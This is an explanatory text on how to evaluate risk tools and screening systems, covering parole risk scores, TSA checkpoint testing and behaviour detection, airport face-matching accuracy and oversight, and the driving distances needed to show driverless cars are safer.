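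The board's own reports show that the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which doesn't support the claim by Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones. The advantage of a fixed rule is that Louisiana officials can't treat people with the same score differently at this stage, whereas in Virginia, Black defendants got longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. But any disparity in the inputs still affects the outcome, and nobody at a hearing can ask whether the instrument might be wrong.

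Paroles have since fallen sharply, but the score is only one reason. ProPublica later found that the board freed 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%. At the old approval rate, the board would have freed about 343 people in those 714 hearings, so its votes explain much of the drop. The score can't explain those votes, because screening out everyone above low risk should have left the board with safer applicants. Landry had appointed five of the seven members, and the new law required every member hearing a case to agree and prisoners to have three years of clean conduct instead of one. The pool of eligible prisoners had also already been shrinking as people were freed under a 2017 reform.

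The low-risk rule was still in force at the time of that count, but the state has made an exception for prisoners it wants to deport. At their hearings in August 2025, the board did not have to require a low score or the three years of clean conduct.

The rule also makes TIGER harder to check. When the board was releasing some people with moderate ratings, such as Allen, the state could follow them to see whether the cut-off was in the right place, but now it will have almost nobody to follow.

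### What a state would have to measure

According to Louisiana's official figures, 22% of people released on parole returned to crime or prison over five years, compared with 40% of those who served their full sentences. This difference doesn't show that parole works, because the parole board had picked the people it thought safest. To learn whether a score helps judges, a state needs a comparison group chosen at random. It could show the score in a random half of cases, as in Wisconsin, or introduce it in randomly chosen courts a year before the others. Using whole courts prevents judges from applying what they learn from the scores to cases without one.

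Staff should calculate the score for everyone, including people whose judges won't see it. Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before it introduced the tool, so Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate them from age and criminal record. The state's sentencing data also left out race and sex, which they recovered by matching names and birth months with court records collected from a public website.

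Reoffending rates are hard to interpret without knowing how sentences changed, because a court can reduce crime for a while by locking up more people. In the version of the Virginia analysis most favourable to the score, new felony charges fell slightly over five to seven years, but sentences had also grown by about 4%. A state should report reoffending both from the day of sentencing, which reflects the crimes that prison prevented, and from the day of release, which does not.

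Verification also requires a record of each override and the reason for it. A Virginia judge who ignored the ticked recommendation and gave a sentence in the usual range didn't have to explain why, so the researchers had to infer from thousands of cases that judges were lenient towards young defendants. A short written reason would have helped them separate judges who knew something the score left out from judges who had a different aim. The state could then compare overrides by race and age among people with the same score, and check whether defendants whom judges thought less risky than their scores indicated did reoffend less.

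A study would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to detect a fall in reoffending from 12% to 10%, and about 16,000 to detect a fall to 11%. A small state might need several years to collect that many cases. It should keep measuring after that, because a study that stopped after Virginia's first two years would have covered only the period when judges gave the score the most attention.

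## How can security screening be tested when attackers are almost never seen?

To find out whether a risk score helps judges, a state needs a few thousand defendants in each group, several hundred of whom will reoffend. Airport screening has far more people to study but almost no attackers, so testers have to stage attacks or measure something else instead.

### Nine attackers in 900 million screenings

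Suppose officers carry out 900 million screenings in a year, and nine of the people they screen are attackers. Their test flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will probably catch all nine attackers, but it will also raise about nine million false alarms, or about a million for each attacker caught.

No sentencing score has error rates anywhere near that low. The problem is the low base rate, which is one in 100 million here, compared with about 30% in the Indiana study. In a group like Indiana's, the same test would be right about 98% of the time when it flagged someone. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce 10,000 false alarms per attacker at the airport.

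Whether nine million false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. TSA put the average search of a passenger who had behaved suspiciously at 13 minutes, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). At that rate, nine million searches would take nearly two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 officers. A country might well accept that much work to stop nine bombs, but it couldn't justify arresting nine million people on the same evidence.

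Because attackers are so rare, airport records also can't show that a way of selecting passengers works. In a year with no attackers, a test that would catch 99% of attackers and a lottery that picks 1% of passengers at random would both produce a record of nine million searches and nobody caught. To measure a detection rate of around 90% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 35 attackers, which would take four years if there were nine a year and 350 years if there were one every ten years.

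False alarms are much easier to measure because almost no passengers are attackers, so the share flagged is nearly equal to the false positive rate. TSA could calculate this rate for every machine and every group of travellers. But in 2022 GAO still had to recommend that TSA collect data on which passengers its body scanners flag for extra screening. Airport officials and groups such as the Sikh Coalition had said that the scanners flag some people more often, including transgender passengers, people with disabilities and those who wear religious headwear. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2023) reports that TSA has since taken steps to collect the data.

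### What certification proves about a scanner

To measure how often screening misses attacks, testers have to supply the threats themselves. Before TSA deploys a scanner, it certifies that the machine meets a detection standard. If a machine flags 270 of 300 bags containing staged threats, its detection rate for those threats is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Testers can also run harmless bags through the machine and count the false alarms.

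That result applies only to the threats the testers chose, and only while the machine stays in the condition in which they tested it. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, tested some explosives detectors and liquid scanners already in use at airports, and some no longer met the requirements. Officers calibrate the machines regularly, but GAO points out that calibration shows only that a machine is minimally operational. The department's inspector general similarly found that TSA was not monitoring the detection rate or speed of body scanners after installing them (DHS OIG, 2020).

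TSA began requiring reviews of deployed equipment in 2020. By October 2023, GAO saw "notable progress", as Passenger Terminal Today reported, although most of GAO's recommendations on screening technology were still open.

Testing is also of little use if officials buy the equipment regardless of the result. DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* (2021) examined scanners that build a three-dimensional picture of a carry-on bag. TSA planned to spend more than $1.2 billion to buy and maintain them. It required them to screen an average of 200 items an hour, but they screened 170, compared with about 354 for the older X-ray machines. DHS rules called for a plan to fix such a shortfall or a review of the requirement, but the department let TSA go ahead, and TSA began installing 300 of the scanners in December 2019.

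TSA officials said they had accepted slower screening in return for better detection, and the auditors agreed that detection had improved. That may have been a sensible trade, but the way DHS approved a new detection algorithm is harder to excuse. TSA asked to switch on the algorithm in July 2020, saying it would find more threats and let passengers leave laptops and liquids in their bags. The auditors found that DHS approved the change without the assessment its rules required from its test director, and without recording the decision in a memorandum.

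DHS replied that the auditors had misunderstood how it buys equipment. It said the algorithm was already loaded on the scanners and that an updated TSA evaluation supported switching it on. The inspector general's office now lists its recommendation for an independent assessment as closed. The auditors' objection was still a good one, because a new algorithm changes which bags set off an alarm, so results for the old version can't establish how well the new one works.

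### 67 failures in 70 covert tests

Even a scanner that works perfectly needs an officer who responds properly to its alarms, so undercover investigators test the whole checkpoint by trying to carry mock explosives or weapons through it. In the best-known case, investigators from the inspector general's office got banned items through in 67 of 70 tests, as ABC News first reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). The full results are secret, but government officials confirmed these figures to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

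If the 70 tests were a fair sample of similar attempts, the true failure rate was between 88% and 99%. John Roth, the inspector general at the time, described the completed audit to a Senate subcommittee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015). The testers were auditors with no special training, and results were consistent across eight airports. News reports had put the number of airports in the dozens, so the leaked figures may not match the final audit exactly. Roth blamed a combination of technology, procedures and human error. In *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), he added that the tests had covered the software that marks suspicious spots on an outline of the body.

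These tests are the best public evidence on whether checkpoints stop weapons, but they measure only how often screeners miss a weapon, not how often they raise false alarms. A checkpoint that searched everyone by hand for half an hour would do very well on them. They also leave out the steps an attacker must complete before reaching the airport, such as getting a working bomb. On the other hand, a trained attacker might be better than an untrained auditor at getting a weapon through.

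Repeating the tests should show whether security is improving. In 2014 the inspector general's office found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since its 2009 report, despite an investment of more than $550 million. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate in a later round of checkpoint tests at around 80%. That is lower than 67 failures in 70 tests, but the testers may have used different items or airports, and the number of tests is not public. Reliably telling a 90% failure rate from an 80% one takes about 200 tests in each round.

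Officials have also responded to the results in different ways. In 2015 the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered new procedures, retraining and retests of equipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. Roth later counted 22 major corrective actions that TSA had taken or planned.

A decade later, on 1 November 2025, the inspector general issued a classified report on a new round of covert tests. DHS had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that neither DHS nor TSA had replied. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, chosen by Kristi Noem, the secretary at the time, and TSA's leaders were not among them. Noem had told Congress under oath that all the recommendations had been carried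 out. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

### Looking for attackers by their behaviour

An undercover auditor can carry a fake bomb much more easily than he can imitate an attacker's fear. He knows that nobody will die and that he will go home that evening, so whether officers notice his nerves is weak evidence of whether they would notice a real attacker's.

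The TSA spent about $900 million between 2007 and 2012 on a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, trained to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. The scoring worked much like a sentencing questionnaire, but officers judged passengers by eye, usually in less than 30 seconds. Passengers with enough points were searched and casually questioned, and those whose total then reached a higher threshold were referred to the police.

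In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found little reason to think that screening passengers by their behaviour worked. In the reviews it examined, which covered more than 400 studies, people detected lies from behaviour about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Officers also used the scoring system very differently. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours worked. At the 49 airports GAO analysed, officers sent about 61,000 passengers for extra screening, and police arrested 365 of them, or 0.6%. The recorded reasons included false documents, outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared cash.

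An earlier review for the Defense Department had warned against treating such arrests as evidence that officers can spot terrorists. A man with a warrant out for him may be nervous around police, but a suicide bomber may behave differently. TSA referred some cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but officials said they rarely learned what those agencies found.

DHS had tried to test SPOT properly in a study published in 2011. Officers at 43 airports searched 23,265 passengers picked by SPOT and 71,589 supposedly picked at random. According to the study, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on whether the outcome counted was an arrest, a false document, or a serious prohibited or illegal item.

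The comparison favoured SPOT. Suppose a search requires 10 points and a call to the police requires 15. Once the search begins, a passenger picked for his behaviour needs at most five more points for the police to be called, while one picked at random may need all 15. Since police can arrest only people they meet, the first group will have more arrests even if both groups contain the same number of offenders. The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind instead of using the proper random method.

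A small study of a similar programme in another country shows that such a comparison can mislead. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to be sent for further questioning, but the difference disappeared when they were compared with passengers who had similar physical characteristics. The researchers concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

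DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit funding, and called GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs misleading because it used different statistical techniques. GAO answered that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the same data and methods before extending it. Roth, who also criticised SPOT, mentioned two cases in which officials' instincts stopped terrorists. In 1999 a customs officer thought Ahmed Ressam was acting oddly and had his car searched, which uncovered explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned away a man whom investigators later identified as the intended twentieth hijacker of September 11. These cases show that an official's instinct can stop a terrorist, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many attackers went unnoticed or how many innocent people seemed odd.

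TSA later cut its list to 36 signs and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for those signs. Most of the 175 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The other three sources supported eight of the signs, leaving 28 with no valid evidence. The programme still had some 2,400 officers and cost $186 million, according to BuzzFeed.

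### Quiet Skies and other ways of sorting passengers by risk

TSA can also sort passengers before they reach the airport, using what the government knows about them. But Roth told the Senate that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence services, and that groups had recruited many of them for that reason. Even a perfect watch list of known suspects would have picked out only two. Lists have grown since then, but Roth's conclusion that every passenger needs some screening still seems right.

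TSA began writing selection rules in 2010 to try to find people who are on no watch list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two sets. Silent Partner rules selected passengers for extra screening on flights to the United States. Quiet Skies rules, a subset of these, covered the same travellers' later flights for a limited time. From March 2018, TSA gave priority to putting air marshals on flights with Quiet Skies passengers. The marshals noted whether these passengers were fidgeting, sweating or staring, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). The programme therefore combined rules that nobody had shown to work with behaviour detection, for which the evidence is weak.

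TSA had measured success only by how many Quiet Skies passengers the government later added to its terrorist watch list. This left out the 93% of Silent Partner's rules that weren't part of Quiet Skies. The measure is also partly circular, because the same intelligence might lead TSA to write a rule and another agency to put someone on the list. A person whom air marshals are watching also has more chances to attract suspicion.

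DHS OIG (2020) found that TSA had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked. According to The Points Guy, the programme led to just one passenger being refused travel from fiscal year 2015 to 2019.

A fairer test was possible because Secure Flight also selects some passengers at random for the same search that the rules trigger. TSA could compare how often officers find something dangerous or illegal in the two groups, provided the officers don't know why each passenger was selected. This would avoid SPOT's worst mistakes. It still couldn't show that the rules catch attackers, but a rule that led to such finds no more often than random selection would need a strong justification.

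Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended TSA's Quiet Skies program in June 2025. She said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single attack, and accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Attackers are so rare that the lack of a foiled attack is poor evidence that the program didn't work. The inspector general's finding that TSA had no way of measuring the program's success was a better reason to close it.

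Risk rules can also reduce screening. TSA's PreCheck programme gives passengers a faster check, and TSA extended it from people it had vetted individually to broad categories of travellers it assumed were safe. Roth reported that one of these travellers was a felon with several convictions for violent crimes committed while in a domestic terrorist group. TSA at first rejected most of his office's 17 recommendations on PreCheck, but later dropped some of the rules. It had also expected to need fewer screeners because of risk-based screening, and proposed cutting 1,441 in one budget and 1,666 in the next. Roth blamed those decisions for the long lines of summer 2016.

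Searching some low-risk passengers at random makes it harder for an attacker to rely on trusted status. TSA could use a lottery like Felten's to let passengers verify the random selection.

### How much has to be secret?

Airports have a better case for secrecy than courts do. Someone who knows what a scanner misses can plan around it, while a defendant who knows how a risk score works still can't change his age or past convictions. Even Roth, who harshly criticized TSA's performance, thought it was right to classify detailed test results and specific weaknesses, and he could still tell the public that the results were "disappointing and troubling".

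But much of what the public needs to know would be useless to an attacker, including costs, goals, false alarm rates for different groups and the quality of the supporting research. GAO's 2013 report left out the sensitive details of SPOT, and readers could still see why the study supporting the program was unreliable. For body scanners, Defense Daily reported that the required speed of 150 people an hour is public but the required detection rate is classified.

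Whether to publish overall failure rates is harder to decide. The 67-out-of-70 figure might encourage an attacker, although he couldn't learn from it how to get past a checkpoint. It also gave the public its clearest measure of how checkpoints were performing. Publicity from the leak may have helped to force changes, but it wasn't the only cause, because Johnson had already demanded a plan within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results. As a compromise, TSA could publish overall rates after it has fixed the specific weaknesses, with enough information about the number of tests to compare one year with another.

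Secrecy is much harder to defend when it keeps information from the people who are supposed to check the screening. DHS asked 12 outside experts to assess the SPOT study at a one-day meeting but didn't let them see the behavioural signs, the data or the full report. TSA said they didn't need these to judge the method, but several of the experts disagreed. In the case CBS News reported, secrecy restrictions prevented the inspector general from discussing a weakness with the agency that had to fix it. Security clearances exist so that people can share such information without publishing it.

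### Who can check on the public's behalf

Since passengers can't see most of the evidence, they depend on a handful of institutions that can see more.

| Who checks | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DHS's test director | Assess equipment before TSA buys it | Works for the department making the purchase |
| DHS's inspector general | Run covert tests and read classified records | Can't force TSA to act, and the secretary can restrict findings |
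| GAO | Examine an agency's data, research and methods | Can only make recommendations |
| Congress | Question officials, change the law and cut funding | Most members may not see the key findings |
| Journalists and civil rights groups | Expose programmes and publicise failures | Often depend on leaks |

They work best in combination. When DHS rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation on behaviour detection, GAO took the matter to Congress. GAO now counts its request to Congress as implemented, citing the department's 2015 funding law.

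The process was slower with Quiet Skies. The programme began in 2010 and the Boston Globe exposed it in 2018, according to NewKerala's *Trump administration shuts down 'Quiet Skies' passenger surveillance program*. That October, Congress passed a law requiring regular reviews of the selection rules and a GAO study of whether they worked. After the inspector general's audit in 2020, Senator Roger Wicker wrote to TSA to ask what outcomes the programme was meant to achieve and how the agency was measuring them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*).

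## How accurate is face matching at the airport checkpoint, and who has checked?

The identity check is one of the easier parts of airport screening to test, because testers can recruit volunteers whose names they know and count how often the machine recognises them. They can also give a volunteer someone else's passport and see whether the machine detects the mismatch.

TSA's standard machine, the CAT-2, scans a traveller's document, checks that it is genuine, looks up her flight and takes her photograph. It then uses *one-to-one matching* to compare that photograph with the one on the document. A newer programme for PreCheck members, Touchless ID, uses *one-to-many search*. The traveller shows no document, and the software looks for her face in a gallery of photographs passengers have already given the government, such as passport pictures. *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more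 airports* (The Spokesman-Review) reported plans to extend the programme from 28 airports to 65 in spring 2026.

### Thresholds and galleries

Photographs of the same person differ, and some strangers look alike, so face-matching software will make two kinds of error wherever an agency sets the similarity threshold for a match. It will reject some people carrying their own passports (false rejections) and accept some carrying another person's (false matches). Raising the threshold causes more false rejections and fewer false matches.

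Searching a gallery gives the software many more chances to make a false match. If each comparison has probability f of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a stranger will match at least one of N photographs with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. The table uses invented error rates for one matcher at two thresholds. The last three columns concern a person who should match nobody.

| Threshold | Genuine travellers rejected | False match against one photograph | Against 1,000 | Against 100,000 |
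|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| High | 1% | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |

At the low threshold, the matcher would compare travellers with their passports reasonably well but would be useless for searching even a small gallery. An agency can raise the threshold, which turns away more genuine travellers, or keep the gallery small, for example by including only people due to fly that day.

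A well-known test shows the effect of a large gallery. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it falsely matched 28 members. Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* still cites this result against face scans at airports. The software compared each of about 535 members with every photograph, so it made roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons, which would be an excellent rate for checking passports. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold too low.

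### What the tests found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests algorithms on large collections of official photographs. Its 2019 study of group differences covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. With good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, and the rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the gap. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than other age groups. False rejections varied much less between groups. In NIST's tests since then, the best algorithms make far fewer errors, but false matches are still more common in some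 groups than in others.

In one-to-one matching, a difference in false match rates between groups mostly affects security, because it makes some impostors more likely to get through. In a search, it can also lead the software to match an innocent person to someone else's photo. Suppose the false match rate is one in 100,000 for most people but one in 10,000 within one group. Both rates are tiny when the software compares a traveler with a single passport photo, but in a search of 1,000 people from the same group, the chance of a false match is about 1% at the lower rate and about 10% at the higher one.

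DHS tested TSA's equipment in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers at a mock checkpoint. It published the results in January 2025, and Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* summarizes them. On the CAT-2, taking the photograph and matching it each worked more than 99% of the time, and the whole check took 23 seconds on average. Black volunteers had the lowest matching rate, at 98%, but DHS found no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone.

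The difference between 98% and 99% means that the machine failed to match Black volunteers at least twice as often as the average volunteer, though chance could explain this. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems*, DHS said, in discussing systems used at the border, that this round of testing could reliably detect only differences of 5% or more. A test needs roughly 2,300 people in each group to tell a 1% rejection rate from a 2% one, which may be more than DHS had in all its groups together. "No significant difference" here therefore means only that any difference is probably not large.

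These success rates also describe travellers using their own passports, so they don't show how often the machine would accept someone carrying another person's. NIST found the largest group differences in this kind of error. An impostor would choose a passport whose owner looked like him, so a false match rate measured on random pairs of strangers would understate the risk.

Touchless ID's matching was more than 99% accurate, but the software that first confirms a photograph contains a face worked only 93% of the time. Biometric Update reports that the second rate varied from 88% to 97% with skin tone, race, gender and age. TSA introduced a manual way of taking the photograph, which adds two or three seconds. A test of the matching algorithm alone would have missed the fault, because photographs that failed the first step never reached the algorithm.

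Little of the public evidence comes from working checkpoints. Officials told Nextgov in January 2024 that TSA also runs limited field tests and that DHS scientists analyse the data. Without keeping any photographs, TSA could publish the share of travellers the machine rejects. This share is close to the false rejection rate because impostors are so rare. A large airport screens enough people in a day to measure it precisely, although comparing groups would require some record of who the rejected travellers were.

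### The privacy review that nobody did

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had been investigating TSA's use of face matching for years when President Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member and no quorum, so the findings came out in May as a staff report, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

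By April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 CAT-2 machines at more than 250 airports. The board's staff called the standard check a "nearly ideal case of data protection", because both images usually stayed on the machine for only a few seconds. But they wanted regular audits and better records of who had access to the machines.

DHS's policy on face recognition, Directive 026-11, required the department's chief privacy officer to review whether TSA's programme complied with privacy rules. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary, Improve Transparency* (2025) reports that PCLOB staff found this review had not happened and that TSA had disclosed no schedule for one. A separate inspector general audit found that the DHS Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying which reviews were due or for following them through, which may help explain why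 this one had not happened (Biometric Update, *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*).

It is unclear whether the directive still applies in its original form. DHS took it off its public website and did not confirm to the board that it was still official policy. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it remained in place but was under review. In October 2026, Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* still raised the question of whether that review had changed anything. The directive also requires the department to test its systems for accuracy and bias, so weakening it could deprive the public of its main source of results for TSA's actual machines.

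### What the inspector general found

In November 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked the DHS inspector general to examine the programme. The inspector general replied that his office had just announced an audit of how far the technology improved the screening of travellers while protecting their privacy (Cuffari, 2025). The audit report is dated 15 September 2026, but only a summary is public.

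In routine use, the machines and TSA's staff deleted passengers' information promptly, as federal rules require. But Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* reports that a vendor could copy images of driving licences and passports while fixing or upgrading the machines. TSA had no clear policy on this access, didn't track when the vendor extracted images and couldn't verify that it had deleted them properly. TSA also didn't tell passengers that someone might have stored their information. The inspector general called this a "significant weakness".

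The summary doesn't give the number of passengers affected, report any misuse of the images, or name the vendor. Idemia makes the machines and the matching algorithm, but the people with access could have worked for another firm that services the equipment.

This result fits both the board's praise for the standard check and its warning about access. An inspector could have watched a thousand travellers pass through and seen every image disappear on time without learning what a technician copied that evening, which only a log of access to the machine would have shown.

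TSA deliberately keeps some images during announced tests. Selected machines can hold them for 24 hours before staff move them to an encrypted drive, and DHS researchers can keep some for up to 24 months. Some storage is hard to avoid, because researchers need photographs of real travellers to learn why the software rejected them. TSA posts signs during these tests, so travellers have at least a chance to find out about the storage, which they didn't have when the vendor copied images.

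The inspector general made three recommendations on privacy. TSA agreed with all of them, but the two sides had not settled on an adequate response to one when the summary came out.

Auditors also used fraudulent identification to covertly test how well the machines and officers detect impostors. These tests are the most relevant to whether the programme improves security, but their results are secret. The public knows only that they led to three findings and six recommendations, that TSA rejected one recommendation, and that two remained unresolved.

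### Can travellers refuse, and what does the match prevent?

A traveller can decline the photograph and have an officer check her document instead. This is a real choice only if she knows about it and isn't penalised for refusing. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns on harms from AI, collected accounts from hundreds of travellers over two years. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that 99% were not told aloud that they could refuse and that half did not report seeing a sign. Engadget adds that 67% reported negative treatment for refusing, such as verbal abuse or public shaming.

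The Algorithmic Justice League invited travellers to send in scorecards and publicised the project on social media, according to its report *Comply to Fly?*. People whom an officer had treated badly had more reason to respond, so the 67% probably overstates how common bad treatment is. The 99% is harder to dismiss, because travellers had less reason to write in about an officer's silence, and if officers routinely gave a spoken notice, far more travellers would have reported one. A better study would send pairs of similar testers through the same checkpoint, have one of each pair, chosen at random, refuse the face scan, and compare their delays and treatment.

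The board's staff recommended keeping the programme voluntary. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a bill that EPIC supports, would require this by law and forbid worse treatment of people who refuse. After the inspector general's report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged travellers to opt out. The auditors had found that the vendor could copy images of documents. Travellers who opt out avoid the live photograph, but they may not be protected from this weakness, since officers still need to see their documents.

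Face matching can help catch someone travelling on another person's genuine document, which could matter a great deal if the traveller is on the No Fly List. But a forged licence with the impostor's own photograph would match his face, so the machine's check of the document has to catch the forgery. Face matching also doesn't stop an attacker who is on no watch list, since he can use his own passport.

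The benefit therefore depends on how many people try to fly on a borrowed identity, and how many of them an officer comparing faces by eye would miss. The covert tests may help those allowed to read them estimate the second number. TSA could help the public estimate the first by publishing a yearly count of the impostors its machines catch. The count would leave out those who got through, but it would give the public some idea of what the programme achieves and tell an attacker little.

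TSA has asked for $41 million in its 2027 budget to buy and install more of the machines. It says the money would bring full deployment forward from 2042 to 2029.

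## How many miles show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

TSA doesn't publish how many impostors its machines catch, but companies that run driverless cars have to report their crashes to the federal government. One of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. The crash reports and mileage are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. Fatal crashes are so rare that the data can't yet show whether its cars kill fewer people.

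### Why 250 million miles is the minimum

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so r is about 3/n. A fleet with a death rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the *rule of three*.

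American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that level, a driverless fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012).

Kalra and Paddock applied this argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a required distance of 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it could be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road.

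A fleet that drives that far will probably be in a fatal crash at some point, even if it is much safer than human drivers. Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to show that it is safer. The table applies the same 95% test against a human rate of 1.2.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 | Fleet's observed rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 0 |
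| 1 | 395 million | 0.25 |
| 2 | 525 million | 0.38 |
| 5 | 876 million | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.4 billion | 0.71 |

How far a fleet has to drive to prove it is safer than human drivers depends mostly on how much safer it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving it was safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If its death rate were 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. But a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of proving it was safer after 525 million miles, because it would probably have had no more than two deaths by then.

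The calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that this requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Driverless fleets violate this assumption whenever a company updates the software or enters a new city. Miles driven by last year's software are still evidence about this year's only to the extent that the update didn't introduce a new fault.

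Human driving changes too. The US death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). A fleet with 260 million miles and no deaths would pass against the 2024 rate but fail against the 2025 one. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the minimum to about 300 million miles. Winter rates tend to be low, though, so the full-year rate may be higher.

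### How the insurers' researchers got from 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Less serious crashes are now common enough to compare. The most careful outside comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. It covers July 2021 to December 2024.

The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different things. Companies had to tell the government about almost any contact. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, which was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, and many don't report even those crashes. The researchers therefore cut the companies' reports down to the kind of crash that a person would have reported:

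1. They started with 1,692 federal records and merged duplicates and updates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had too little description to judge. That left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, 159 in all.
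4. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of the 89 there was no human driver in the car.

Waymo's cars were involved in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. In the same cities and years, human drivers were involved in 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both counts leave out motorways, where Waymo wasn't yet running without a driver. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate for all these crashes and 81% lower for those that injured someone.

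The table gives the results by city. The last column is a 95% margin of error, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each city.

| | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
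| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |

Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin, too few to show whether the city is an exception. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. One crash fewer would have put its rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. With so few crashes, Waymo's cars there could be far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers.

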